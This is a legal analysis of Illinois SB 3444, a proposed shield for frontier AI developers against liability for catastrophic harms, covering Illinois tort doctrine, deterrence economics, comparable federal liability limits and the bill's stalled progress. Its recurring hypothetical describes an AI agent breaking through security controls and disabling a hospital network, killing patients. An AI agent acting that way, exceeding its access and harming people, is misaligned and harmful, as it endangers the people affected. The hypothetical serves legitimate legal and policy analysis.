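In the last column, the same agent disables the same network, but 90 patients die and nobody else is seriously injured. The deaths are not a critical harm, so the families can sue for negligence. At $5 million a death, the developer would owe $450 million, whereas it would owe the families nothing for 120 deaths without proof of recklessness. In practice, an outage that killed 90 patients would probably seriously injure at least ten more, and the shield would then apply.

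The shield might not block every claim from the outage. Suppose the hospital also has to replace $40 million of ruined equipment. The 120 deaths are a critical harm, but $40 million of property damage is far below the bill's threshold. Read literally, the bill would let the hospital sue for its equipment and a patient sue for a minor injury, but would stop the families from suing for the deaths. The developer would argue that the shield covers all liability from the same event, but little in the text supports that argument.

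SB 3444 could also make recklessness harder to prove by ending the negligence claim early. Illinois courts expect a complaint to allege specific facts, and families rarely know at the start what a company's managers knew. Today, the negligence claim would take them into discovery, when each side must hand over documents, and those documents might contain evidence of recklessness. If the judge had already dismissed that claim, the families would need a whistleblower, a leak or a government investigation to supply the facts for a recklessness claim.

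Families who proved recklessness could recover in full, because the bill sets no cap. They could also ask for punitive damages, which Illinois has allowed in most wrongful-death cases since 2023.

### What counts as recklessness in Illinois

SB 3444 does not define "recklessly". In civil cases, Illinois judges more often use the term "willful and wanton conduct". The state's Tort Immunity Act, which protects local governments from many lawsuits, defines this as conduct that shows an intention to cause harm or "utter indifference to or conscious disregard for" the safety of others.

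An older definition of willful and wanton conduct is easier for victims to meet. In *Schneiderman v. Interstate Transit Lines* (1946), the state supreme court included a defendant who learns of an impending danger and then fails to take ordinary care to prevent it, or who fails, "through recklessness or carelessness", to discover a danger that ordinary care would have revealed. The court acknowledged in *Ziarko v. Soo Line Railroad* (1994) that willful and wanton conduct can range from only slightly worse than negligence to only slightly short of intentional wrongdoing, depending on the case.

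The hospital families would rely on *Schneiderman*, because the developer carelessly failed to discover a danger that its usual test might have revealed. The developer would cite the Illinois Criminal Code, under which a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". A court would probably require some awareness of the danger, because if carelessness were enough to prove recklessness, the shield would protect hardly anyone who needed it.

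Two 2017 Illinois Supreme Court decisions would help the developer. In *Barr v. Cunningham*, a student suffered an eye injury playing floor hockey in gym class. The teacher had not required the available goggles but had used plastic sticks and soft balls. The court ruled for her because she had taken some precautions, even if they were inadequate. In *Cohen v. Chicago Park District*, a cyclist fell at a crack in a path. The park district knew about the crack and had started arranging a repair, and the court held that its slowness was not willful and wanton.

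A frontier developer would have many precautions to point to. Its protocol and transparency report would list the tests it ran and the safeguards it added, so the documents that qualified it for the shield would also help it defend against a claim of recklessness. Under the reasoning in *Barr*, omitting one test among dozens looks more like inadequate precaution than indifference.

The outcome would therefore depend on what the company's internal records revealed. These three invented records concern the same skipped test:

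| What the families find | Likely result under SB 3444 |
|---|---|
| A checklist with the test left blank, and no sign that anybody noticed | Negligence at most, so the families lose |
| Results from an earlier version that broke through security controls in 4 of 50 trials, and a plan to fix the problem after release | Uncertain. The developer knew of the danger, but it would compare its plan to the repair in *Cohen* |
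| A message warning that the agent could shut down a hospital, and a manager's reply ordering the release without the test | Probably recklessness, so the families win |

A developer that skips the test can also say it had no idea what the agent could do, because there are no results to prove otherwise. If it had run the test, seen the agent break into networks and released it anyway, it would have created evidence against itself. The *Schneiderman* definition partly solves this problem, so victims have good reason to argue for it.

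Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable regardless of fault, and that SB 3444 sets the bar "very low". She expected intent to be "very hard" to prove when AI is involved. Her concern about proof applies less to recklessness, which a single internal message could establish.

The bill is also ambiguous about which risks the developer must have known about to lose the shield, and this could decide a close case. The developer loses the shield if it recklessly caused "the critical harms". Suppose its managers knew that the agent might break into a network and expose private records, but never imagined that anyone would die. The developer would argue that it was reckless about privacy, not about 120 deaths. The families would answer that a company aware of a serious danger should not escape liability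 because the result was worse than it expected. A court would probably require awareness of some risk to life, though not of a risk to 100 people.

### Who has to prove what?

SB 3444 does not assign the burden of proof, and Illinois law offers two models. One comes from the state law that protects teachers from liability for negligent supervision. Under the Illinois Supreme Court's decision in *Henrich v. Libertyville High School* (1998), an injured student "must plead and prove" willful and wanton misconduct. If a court followed that rule, the hospital families would have to prove that the developer was reckless.

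The other model comes from suits against local governments. In *Van Meter v. Darien Park District* (2003), the state supreme court treated immunity as a defense that the government body had to raise and prove. SB 3444's wording fits this model fairly well. A developer escapes liability "if" it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly "and" it published the documents, so both look like conditions the developer must satisfy.

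The developer and the victims would most likely split the burden of proof. The developer would have to prove that the harm was critical and that it had published and followed its protocol, because the developer is claiming the protection and has the records. The victims would probably have to prove recklessness, since people who accuse a defendant of serious fault normally have to prove it. The split would matter most when there is little evidence. If the developer had deleted its test logs under a routine policy and nobody could reconstruct what the managers knew, the side with the burden of proof would lose.

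### Who else could the families sue?

The shield protects only developers. The families could still sue the billing company for giving the agent too much access, or the hospital for having no backup system. In each case, they would have to prove that the defendant itself had been careless. If both had acted reasonably, the families would have nobody left to sue for negligence.

SB 3444 would leave companies that deploy AI as the main targets of lawsuits after a catastrophe. Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), would have provided for product liability suits against developers. Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced it the day after Cunningham filed SB 3444. It would have made a deployer liable as a developer if the deployer had materially changed the product or had caused the harm by deliberately misusing it in violation of the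 warranty's terms.

How much the families could collect would depend on Illinois's rules on shared fault. Traditionally, each defendant who helped cause a single injury was liable for all of it. This rule, called joint and several liability, protects victims when one defendant has no money. Section 2-1117 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure changed the rule for defendants with "less than 25%" of the fault, according to Leagle's copy of *Unzicker v. Kraft Food Ingredients*. They remain liable for all medical expenses but owe only their own share of other damages.

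The jury in *Unzicker* put 1% of the fault on Kraft and 99% on another company, Nogle. It awarded $788,000 in nonmedical damages and $91,400 in medical damages, according to Illinois Courts. Under Section 2-1117, Kraft therefore owed $7,880 of the nonmedical damages but could have to pay all of the medical damages.

Suppose the hospital jury would put 70% of the fault on the developer, 20% on the hospital and 10% on the billing company. This example ignores medical expenses, since nearly all of the $600 million is for the deaths.

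| | Developer | Hospital | Billing company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | Liable for all $600 million | $120 million | $60 million |
| SB 3444, if the jury still counts the developer's fault | Nothing | $120 million | $60 million |
| SB 3444, if the jury ignores the developer's fault | Nothing | Liable for all $600 million | Liable for all $600 million |

Under current law, the families could collect the full amount from the developer. In the second row, they could recover at most $180 million. In the third row, the hospital's share rises to two-thirds and the billing company's to one-third, so both pass 25% and each is liable for the full amount. The families could then recover $600 million, but only if the hospital and the billing company had that much money or insurance.

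The third row is somewhat more likely. WorkCompCentral reports that a plurality of the Illinois Supreme Court has held that juries should leave out defendants who have settled when they divide the fault. A court might treat a developer dismissed under the shield the same way, although a dismissal is not a settlement. If the families' claim against the hospital counted as medical malpractice, the hospital would be liable for the full amount either way, because Illinois exempts malpractice suits from the 25% rule.

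The hospital would then want its money back from the developer. Illinois contribution law lets a defendant that has paid "more than his pro rata share" recover from others at fault (quoted in *Best v. Taylor Machine Works*, Illinois Supreme Court, 1997). There is some precedent for allowing this despite an immunity. In *Doyle v. Rhodes* (1984), the same court let a defendant seek contribution from an employer that the injured worker could not successfully sue. But SB 3444 provides that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms", regardless of who brings the claim. A court would probably reject the hospital's claim, because the shield would accomplish little if the hospital could recover from the developer.

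Insurers would face the same obstacle. An insurer that pays for a customer's loss can usually sue in the customer's place, but its case is no stronger than the customer's would have been. A health insurer could not recover the cost of treating a patient who later died if the patient's family had no claim. The insurer that replaced the hospital's equipment might recover its money, since the hospital could argue that its property damage was not part of the critical harm.

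### State lawsuits, earlier harms and other states

SB 3444 does not say whether the shield applies to suits by the state. The phrase "shall not be held liable" is broad enough to cover a suit by the Attorney General to recover the public cost of the outage. The shield probably would not block a penalty for false advertising, because that penalty would punish the deception, not the critical harm. For example, if the developer had told customers that its agents could not bypass security controls, the state could seek a penalty for that statement even if nobody had died.

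The bill sets no effective date. Under the state's default rules, a bill that passed by the end of May 2026 would have taken effect on 1 January 2027. The shield would probably not cover deaths before that date because of the rule against applying substantive changes retroactively, which the Illinois Appellate Court repeated in *Doe v. Lyft, Inc.* (2020).

A death in 2027 caused by a model released in 2026 is a harder case. The developer would argue that the harm came after the Act took effect and that it had already published suitable documents when it released the model. Nothing in the bill's text excludes that argument. A developer that had published no transparency report in 2026 could not meet the condition retroactively, though it might use one of the alternatives.

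The bill also doesn't address victims and companies outside Illinois. When people from different states sue each other, Illinois courts apply the law of the state with the strongest connection to the dispute, which they generally presume is the state where the injury happened. In *Townsend v. Sears, Roebuck* (2007), a child in Michigan lost part of a foot to a riding mower. His family sued in Illinois, where Sears had its headquarters, but the Illinois Supreme Court applied Michigan law.

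By the same reasoning, Illinois law would probably govern deaths in a Chicago hospital even if the developer were in California. If the deaths happened in an Indiana hospital, Indiana law would probably apply, without the shield, even if the families sued in Chicago.

Suppose the agent disabled three hospitals and killed 50 people in Illinois, 40 in Indiana and 30 in Wisconsin. The definition of critical harm has no geographical limit, so the total of 120 meets the threshold. The Illinois families would lose their negligence claims partly because of the deaths in Indiana and Wisconsin, while families in those two states could still sue.

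The Illinois families could try suing in California, but a court there might apply the Illinois shield anyway. In *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), a man sued a company based outside Oklahoma over asbestos exposure in Oklahoma, and the California Supreme Court applied an Oklahoma time limit that defeated his claim. The court reasoned that a state has an interest in protecting businesses that operate there, wherever they are based. Illinois could claim the same interest.

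### Would the shield survive the Illinois Constitution?

Illinois courts have struck down several laws that limited what injured people could recover, so the families would probably challenge the shield. Their best argument is that it violates the state constitution's special legislation clause, which forbids the legislature from favoring a select group without a reasonable basis.

*Best* is the leading case. Vernon Best was driving a forklift when its mast collapsed and its hydraulic fluid caught fire, burning 40% of his body. A 1995 law capped damages for pain, disfigurement and other noneconomic harm at $500,000. The Illinois Supreme Court struck down the cap partly because it took money only from the people with the worst injuries. The court held that even if the cap saved money overall, the legislature could not put the whole burden of those savings on "one class of injured plaintiffs".

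SB 3444 has a similar weakness, because any public benefit from protecting developers would come at the expense of the victims of the largest disasters. The 1995 law still let Best recover his medical expenses, his lost earnings and up to $500,000 more, whereas SB 3444 would take away the entire negligence claim.

The threshold strengthens the argument because the family of a patient who died could sue if 89 others had died but not if 119 had, although its loss would be the same. *Best* relied on *Grasse v. Dealer's Transport*, a 1952 decision that struck down a law making an injured worker's right to damages depend on whether the person at fault happened to be covered by the workers' compensation system. The number of other people who died in the same outage is at least as much a matter of chance.

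The developer would rely on *Doe v. Lyft*. A woman whose Lyft driver had sexually assaulted her sued the company under the strict rules that apply to taxis, buses and other common carriers. A state law exempted ride-sharing companies from those rules, and a panel of the Illinois Appellate Court upheld the exemption by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that legislators could rationally want a new industry to grow, and that a court may "hypothesize reasons" for a law even if no legislator gave them. The developer could suggest that a single enormous verdict might drive AI companies out of Illinois, or that the promise of immunity would encourage them to publish safety information.

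But the judges also emphasized that passengers choose between a taxi and a Lyft. The hospital patients made no such choice, and most would never have heard of the agent. The exemption was also narrower than SB 3444's shield, because the woman could still sue Lyft for its own negligence in hiring and supervising the driver, a kind of claim SB 3444 would bar.

The Illinois Supreme Court never ruled on the Lyft exemption. It dismissed the appeal in January 2022 after the parties settled (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022). Lawmakers later advanced a measure to end the exemption (NPR Illinois, 2023).

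The shield would face a serious special legislation challenge but might well survive it. Courts presume that a law is constitutional and require only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, which developers could probably show. But the court in *Best* applied the same lenient test and still struck down the cap.

The right-to-remedy clause would help the families less. It provides that "[e]very person shall find a certain remedy in the laws" for injuries to person or property, according to 50 Constitutions' *Right to Remedy and Justice*. Illinois courts have not read the clause to rule out a law that leaves a dead patient's family with nothing, although its wording seems to do so.

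The closest precedent is the Illinois Supreme Court's *Sullivan v. Midlothian Park District* (1972). A seven-year-old girl was hurt on a park merry-go-round. State law protected park districts from negligence claims but not from claims of willful and wanton negligence, much as SB 3444 would protect developers. The court upheld the law and called an earlier version of the clause "an expression of a philosophy", not a guarantee of any particular remedy. The girl could still sue because the park district had insurance, and a separate provision waived the immunity of insured districts. SB 3444 has no such provision, so a developer's insurance would not help the hospital families.

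The families could point out that *Sullivan* involved a public park and that AI developers are private companies. But the court in *Sullivan* also relied on *Clarke v. Storchak* (1943), which upheld a law protecting private drivers from their passengers' negligence claims. The families could add that the older constitution said people "ought to" find a remedy, while the present one says "shall". That change has made little difference so far. In 1946 the court used the clause to strike down a complete ban on suits over broken engagements and adultery, but challenges based on the clause have failed since 1958, according to Parness in *Survey of Illinois Law*. In the 1980s, under the present wording, the court upheld two immunities against such challenges. Because SB 3444 leaves recklessness claims in place, a challenge based on this clause would probably fail too.

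The last possible ground is separation of powers. In *Lebron v. Gottlieb Memorial Hospital* (2010), a case about a girl who suffered severe brain damage at birth, the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a 2005 law's caps on noneconomic damages in malpractice cases. The caps were $1 million against hospitals and $500,000 against doctors. The court reasoned that reducing an excessive jury award is a judge's job, and that a cap does it automatically, regardless of the facts of the case. The court had given the same reason as its second ground in *Best*.

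*Lebron* would probably not help the hospital families, because SB 3444 would keep the negligence claim from reaching a jury rather than reduce the jury's award. Oddly, the legislature may find it easier to abolish a claim than to limit the damages. Neither *Best* nor *Lebron* settled whether a law that abolishes a claim violates the right to a remedy, since the court decided both cases on other grounds.

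If a court struck down the shield, little of SB 3444 would remain. A developer that had published its protocol and transparency report to qualify for the shield would still face the families' negligence claims, and those documents could be evidence against it.

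## Is it a good bargain to trade liability for disclosure?

Under SB 3444, victims of a critical harm would lose their negligence and strict liability claims, and the public would get two documents about each developer's safety work. OpenAI defended the bill in April 2026 but disavowed the liability shield a month later.

### The case for the bill

One argument is that companies need the same rules everywhere. In testimony for SB 3444, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer objected to a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework, according to Tolomia. Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a technology trade group, made a similar point about state AI laws in general at the Senate hearing where Cunningham presented the bill. Cutinello reports that he said smaller companies struggle to keep up with different state rules, and that some companies might stop operating in Illinois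 if it became a "compliance outlier".

SB 3444 addresses this complaint better than most state bills, because a developer could qualify by following European rules or another state's law. But it would make only the disclosure requirements more uniform. California's and New York's frontier AI laws contain no liability shield, so Illinois would become the outlier on liability. States have also aligned their disclosure rules without giving anyone immunity. Davis Wright Tremaine describes SB 315 as the third state law built on the same core template, after California's and New York's.

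A second argument is that the shield would encourage developers to publish. Illinois had no law requiring a safety protocol when Cunningham filed the bill, and Catlin asked senators for "clear incentives for responsible behavior" without a one-size-fits-all regime, according to Schweikert.

Developers have a legal reason to keep quiet. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when AI companies acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards, they strengthen the case that those standards represent reasonable care. If a company promises three weeks of testing and does two, its victims can use the promise as evidence against it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company not to make any commitments, but the shield would give it a reason to publish them anyway.

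But the bill would probably have done little to change developers' incentive to publish. California's SB 53 already required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and leading companies were publishing system cards before that. *Catastrophic Liability* also concludes that transparency reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. Companies that expect to break their promises have the most to fear from publishing them.

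The third argument, about predictability, is stronger. A jury deciding whether a developer took reasonable care already knows what went wrong, so a test that seemed optional before the disaster can look essential afterward. Two juries could also disagree about whether the same test was necessary.

Some legal scholars favor a regulatory-compliance defense, under which a company that had met a regulator's safety standard would not be liable for failing to do more. The regulator can hire specialists, compare the whole industry and set the standard before anyone is hurt. It can also consider people who benefit from a product, whereas a jury mostly hears about the person the product injured. American courts, however, usually treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, not as a complete defense.

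SB 3444 fits this theory badly, because no regulator would have decided that the developer's precautions were good enough.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a deal with more oversight. Developers that joined a system of private governance would be protected from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. They would remain liable for harm from their own use of the models, and under statutes such as consumer protection laws. The paper also suggests two weaker versions. One would give developers a presumption in their favor that victims could rebut. The other would protect them only when the harm fell below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage.

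SB 3444's shield applies to large harms, starting at $1 billion of property damage. This protects a company from bankruptcy but removes a strong reason to prevent catastrophes, where the public most needs that incentive. A shield limited to smaller harms would keep the incentive in place while sparing the company a stream of lawsuits.

Even the software industry's testimony gives the Illinois version little support. Meghan Pensyl testified to Cunningham's subcommittee for the Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include OpenAI (*Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*, 2026). She objected to strict liability because it assigns responsibility "based on outcomes rather than conduct". She preferred a duty of care, which asks whether a company took reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and thought it would work especially well with a list of specific actions that satisfy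 it. That is close to ordinary negligence with a compliance defense. SB 3444 would remove the negligence claim, and it lists topics for developers to write about rather than precautions for them to take.

The last argument for the shield is about access to AI. OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said that approaches like SB 3444 reduce serious risks "while still allowing this technology to get into the hands of" Illinois residents and businesses, according to Tolomia. Liability could keep a useful model off the market, because a developer that pays for every disaster earns only part of the value its model creates. Whether this is a good reason for the shield depends on the kind of liability it would replace.

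### When would a developer pay for a precaution?

Suppose a developer expects a new AI agent to earn it $7 million before safety and liability costs, and to give users another $50 million in benefits. The agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a critical harm that costs its victims $20 billion, so the expected harm (probability times loss) is $20 million.

A filter would prevent four out of five of these disasters, reducing the chance to 1 in 5,000 and the expected harm to $4 million. It is worth buying because it costs $5 million and prevents $16 million of expected harm.

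Judge Learned Hand used the same comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under his formula, a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, so a developer that skipped the filter would be negligent.

The table shows the developer's expected costs under each rule. It assumes that the developer can pay any judgment, that skipping the filter is careless but not reckless, and that victims win whenever they have a legal claim. Under negligence, victims can recover only for disasters the filter would have prevented, because they must prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm.

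| Rule | Cost without the filter | Cost with the filter | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $16 million in expected damages | $5 million for the filter | Yes |
| Strict liability | $20 million in expected damages | $9 million, including $4 million in expected damages | Yes |
| SB 3444 | Nothing | $5 million for the filter | No |

The shield saves the developer $5 million and leaves the public with $16 million more in expected harm, a net loss of $11 million. For the exchange to break even, the developer's two documents would have to prevent at least $11 million of expected harm in some other way. They might prevent some, since outside researchers could spot a flaw in a test or a competitor could copy a good safeguard. But the developer doesn't have to reveal in either document that it decided against the filter.

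On the same figures, the access argument works against strict liability but not against negligence. Under strict liability, releasing the agent with the filter costs $9 million, more than the $7 million the developer would earn. The developer keeps it off the market, and users lose $50 million of benefits. Under negligence, the developer spends $5 million on the filter, owes nothing for any disaster that still happens, and keeps $2 million. Users also get the agent under SB 3444, but the risk of disaster is five times as high.

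Radice's argument is therefore a reasonable objection to strict liability, but a weak one to negligence.

Jury mistakes make the objection to negligence somewhat stronger. If juries sometimes blamed a developer that had bought the filter, even a careful company would owe some damages. In this example, though, juries would have to make that mistake more than half the time before the developer lost money by releasing the agent. With a thinner profit margin, a lower rate of mistakes would be enough to cause a loss.

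A developer with the shield still has to consider recklessness claims. If it thought victims had a 20% chance of proving recklessness, its expected damages without the filter would be $3.2 million, and it would still skip the filter. The filter would be cheaper only if that chance exceeded about 31%.

The best defense of SB 3444 on deterrence is that companies have reasons besides liability to prevent disasters. A developer whose agent caused $20 billion of damage would lose customers, staff and investors. If it expected those losses to exceed $6.25 billion, it would buy the filter even without the threat of a lawsuit. A large developer might well lose that much. But these losses depend on how customers and investors react, not on how much the victims suffer, and a company might recover its reputation by blaming a customer that gave the agent too much access.

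### Damages that a company cannot pay

Liability is also limited as a deterrent because a company cannot lose more than it has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls an injurer "judgment-proof" when it has too few assets to compensate its victims fully.

Suppose the developer in the example is a start-up worth $2 billion. Victims of a $20 billion disaster could collect at most $2 billion from it, so its expected damages for skipping the filter fall from $16 million to $1.6 million. The filter costs $5 million, so the start-up wouldn't buy it under either negligence or strict liability.

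For this company, the shield removes a deterrent that was already too weak. That is a reason to treat catastrophes differently from ordinary accidents, and it grows stronger as the harm gets larger. If a model caused $1 trillion of damage, even the richest developer might be unable to pay.

But many critical harms would be much smaller. In the hospital outage, 120 deaths led to $600 million in damages, which the start-up could pay. Larger developers could pay much more. In the example, negligence liability makes the filter worthwhile for a company with just $6.25 billion at stake. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was about to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. A company cannot turn its whole valuation into cash for victims, but its shareholders would have a great deal to lose.

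The usual remedy for the judgment-proof problem is to require insurance, because the start-up would not choose to insure against losses that would fall on its victims. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, risk-based premiums make a firm pay for its expected losses in advance and spread the payments over time. The paper cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect from studies of environmental liability, and evidence that compulsory insurance can improve results.

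With $7 billion of compulsory cover, the start-up's premium for this risk would be about $5.6 million without the filter, ignoring the insurer's overheads. With the filter, the start-up would owe nothing in negligence, so spending $5 million would save it $5.6 million. The insurer would have to check that the filter was in place and charge accordingly, because if every developer paid the same premium, the start-up would have no reason to buy the filter.

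SB 3444 would make an insurance requirement much less useful. Insurance puts a price on a company's liability, and a developer protected from negligence claims would have little liability to insure.

### The critics' objections

Anat Lior objects that the fault standard is wrong for a highly dangerous activity. Because a blasting company is strictly liable, it has to consider whether to blast at all, as well as how. On this view, a developer that releases a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon should face the same rule.

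A defender of SB 3444 could reply that AI doesn't belong in the same category as explosives. Courts generally reserve this kind of strict liability for activities that are not in common use and stay highly dangerous even when everyone takes care. Many people use AI models for homework and email. Lior's side could answer that the relevant activity is training frontier models, which only a few companies do.

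The defender may have the stronger argument under current law, and the access example gives some reason to hesitate about strict liability. But these points would justify keeping negligence as the standard, not replacing it with recklessness.

Gabriel Weil objects that developers would give too little in return for their protection. He told Munis that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible". Weil wants the law to increase developers' liability, and has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would do so.

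The best defense of the bargain is that victims' claims may be worth less than they look, because after a catastrophe a developer would dispute that it owed the victims a duty or caused their harm, and might win. The legislature would be trading an uncertain right to compensation for a document the public could read now.

An uncertain claim can still change what a company does. In the filter example, the developer would buy the filter if it thought victims had more than about a 31% chance of winning a negligence claim. The legislature could also ask for more in return for the shield. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbors that offer reduced penalties or immunity to companies that discover violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. Some serious or bad-faith cases are excluded. SB 3444 requires a developer to report what it did about the risks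 it found, but not to fix them.

Anthropic objected that the bill would leave companies unaccountable. Cesar Fernandez, its head of US state and local government relations, told Munis that good transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". His phrase overstates the protection. Victims could still sue over harm that was reckless, intentional or below the bill's thresholds, and prosecutors could still bring criminal charges.

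Anthropic rejected the shield even though it would have protected Anthropic too. The company instead supported SB 3261, the safety plan bill, which would also have made developers liable for certain harms to children. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and Munis describes the two bills they backed as the latest round in a feud between them. That rivalry may explain some of the sharp language.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to Transformer. A defender could point out that the bill would impose almost no costs on anyone unless a rare disaster happened, whereas a badly drafted regulation can burden thousands of businesses every day.

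But developers make safety decisions, such as whether to buy the filter, before they release a model, so the shield could make a disaster more likely from the day it took effect. Bullock's ranking is hard to test against every other state bill, but few laws take a claim away from the victims of a catastrophe without giving them another source of compensation.

### What other liability limits give the public

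Congress has limited liability before, and in two cases it created another way to pay injured people.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. In return, the operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to about $16 billion. If that money runs out, Congress has promised to consider further compensation.

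Nuclear liability systems generally direct all claims to the reactor operator and don't require proof of fault, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators give up their usual defenses after a sufficiently serious accident. Victims therefore accept a limit on total compensation in exchange for claims that are easier to win and money to pay them.

The PREP Act of 2005 gives makers and distributors immunity from liability for vaccines, drugs and other products that the federal government covers in a declared public health emergency. Its immunity is stronger than SB 3444's in one respect, because the only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and recklessness alone doesn't qualify. But the act also created a fund that can pay for medical care, lost income and deaths. The fund is limited, though. Claimants must apply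 within a year of receiving the product, they cannot recover for pain and suffering, and the program has paid only a small fraction of COVID-19 claims.

The closest precedent for SB 3444 is the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025 and Congress has not passed. It would protect AI developers from certain claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. Developers would have to publish and update documents about the model's design, abilities and limitations, and they would lose the protection for reckless or willful misconduct.

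The RISE Act has no compensation fund either, but it leaves injured people someone else to sue. If a doctor carelessly relies on an AI tool that misses a tumor, the patient can still sue the doctor for malpractice. When an AI agent acts alone, as in SB 3444's autonomous conduct route, there may be no careless person to sue instead of the developer.

| Limit on liability | Who is protected | What the public or the victims get |
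|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | The nuclear industry, above a total limit | Compulsory insurance and an industry pool |
| PREP Act | Makers and distributors of emergency medical products, among others | A government compensation fund |
| RISE Act (proposed) | Developers of AI tools that professionals use | Published information, and a professional who can still be sued |
| SB 3444 (proposed) | Frontier developers, for critical harms | A published protocol and transparency report, or compliance with other rules |

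In the hospital outage, a system like Price-Anderson could pay the families' full $600 million whether or not the developer had skipped a test. A fund like the PREP Act's might pay each family several hundred thousand dollars, far less than a jury might award. The RISE Act would not apply, because the agent was acting alone rather than helping a professional serve a client, so the families could sue for negligence. Under SB 3444, the families would have to prove recklessness to get anything from the developer.

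SB 3444 has no compensation fund or insurance requirement. Adding them would have made the bargain much fairer to victims, though copying the nuclear system would not be easy. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much coverage each level of severity requires. A reactor accident happens at a known site with a known operator, while several companies may have built and deployed an AI agent.

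An AI pool would also have fewer members than the nuclear one. About 95 US reactors share the cost of a nuclear accident. If the five companies that Wired expected SB 3444 to cover each contributed $158 million, they would raise $790 million, less than the bill's threshold for property damage. The AI pool would need much larger contributions or government money. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, nuclear accidents have shown that only governments can reliably ensure full compensation once claims exceed what private insurers can pay.

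Lawmakers could still have used part of the nuclear model, for example by requiring each developer to insure itself for $1 billion and pay claims up to that amount without proof of fault, and limiting its liability beyond that. The hospital families would have received their $600 million, and the developer's costs would have been more predictable than under SB 3444 because it would not have to guess whether a jury would call its conduct reckless.

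### What polling shows

The available national polling suggests that most Americans would oppose a liability shield, but it doesn't test SB 3444's exchange of liability for disclosure. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports an online survey of 2,000 adults that the Bullfinch Group conducted from 6 to 11 September 2025, with a margin of error of 2.19 percentage points.

The survey asked which of two statements about "liability protections for AI companies" was closer to the respondent's opinion:

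| Statement, in summary | Adults | Registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed by "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" from AI should be able to hold developers or deployers liable. | 59% | 62% |
| Congress should protect AI companies if their services "cause unintended harm", for example by giving a user help with a chemical or biological attack. | 20% | 20% |
| Unsure | 21% | 18% |

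The survey's wording favored liability. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, put the frightening example only in the statement supporting protecting companies, and neither statement mentioned possible benefits such as wider access to AI. A supporter of SB 3444 could also object that respondents had no option to protect companies that published their safety plans.

The weapons example is still relevant because SB 3444 would protect a developer that unintentionally helped someone carry out a large chemical attack. The same survey found that 76% of adults wanted AI companies to prove their systems were safe before releasing them. SB 3444 would let a developer qualify for the liability shield by describing its tests, without proving that the model was safe.

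## How far did the bill get, and why did it stall?

SB 3444 spent three and a half months in the Illinois Senate without a vote. Its sponsor, Bill Cunningham, chaired the subcommittee considering it. By the time the bill stalled, OpenAI had disowned its central provision.

SB 3444 completed only first reading, when the Senate's secretary reads a new bill's title into the record. To pass the Senate, it still needed a committee's approval and then the votes of at least 30 of the 59 senators at third reading, when the chamber votes on final passage. The House would then have had to pass it through the same process before it went to the governor.

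The table follows the action history published by the Illinois General Assembly, with the April hearings added.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Cunningham filed the bill, and it went to the Assignments Committee after first reading. | Every Senate bill takes this step. |
| 17 February | Assignments sent it to the Executive Committee. | A committee could now consider it. |
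| 18 February | It moved to the AI and Social Media subcommittee. | Cunningham's own panel had it. |
| 13 March | The committee deadline became 27 March. | More time |
| 27 March | The deadline became 24 April. | More time |
| 9 and 10 April | The subcommittee held hearings on AI bills. | Senators heard testimony but did not vote. |
| 24 April | The deadline, now for third reading as well, became 15 May. | More time |
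| 15 May | The deadline became 22 May. | One more week |
| 22 May | The bill went back to Assignments under Rule 3-9(a). | It had missed its last deadline. |

### What the Senate's rules reveal

The Assignments Committee decides which bills other committees may consider. The Senate President picks four of its six members, and the minority leader picks the other two. *SR0004*, the resolution containing the Illinois Senate's rules for 2025 and 2026, limits what the committee may send on in even-numbered years to budget bills and bills the committee considers emergencies or substantially important to the operation of government. SB 3444 passed that test in February, but this was a weak endorsement because many other AI bills did too.

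A Senate subcommittee reports to its parent committee, not directly to the full Senate, so SB 3444 would normally have needed one vote in Cunningham's subcommittee and another in the Executive Committee.

Cunningham was both the bill's main sponsor and the chair of its subcommittee. Committee chairs can kill a bill by never calling it for a vote, but this power usually explains little when the chair is also the sponsor. The rules let a chair choose which bills to take up, and they bar a committee from voting on a bill in its main sponsor's absence unless the sponsor agrees. Nobody could have forced Cunningham to leave the bill off his own subcommittee's agenda. He is also the Senate's President Pro Tempore, a leadership post, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Cunningham (D)*. He may have lacked the votes, or the Executive Committee's leaders may have been unwilling to take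 the bill up.

An entry such as "Deadline Established As May 15" gives the last day on which the bill could clear a stage, not the date of a vote. The Senate President sets these deadlines and can change them at any time. Each extension kept SB 3444 in the subcommittee for another one to four weeks without putting it on an agenda.

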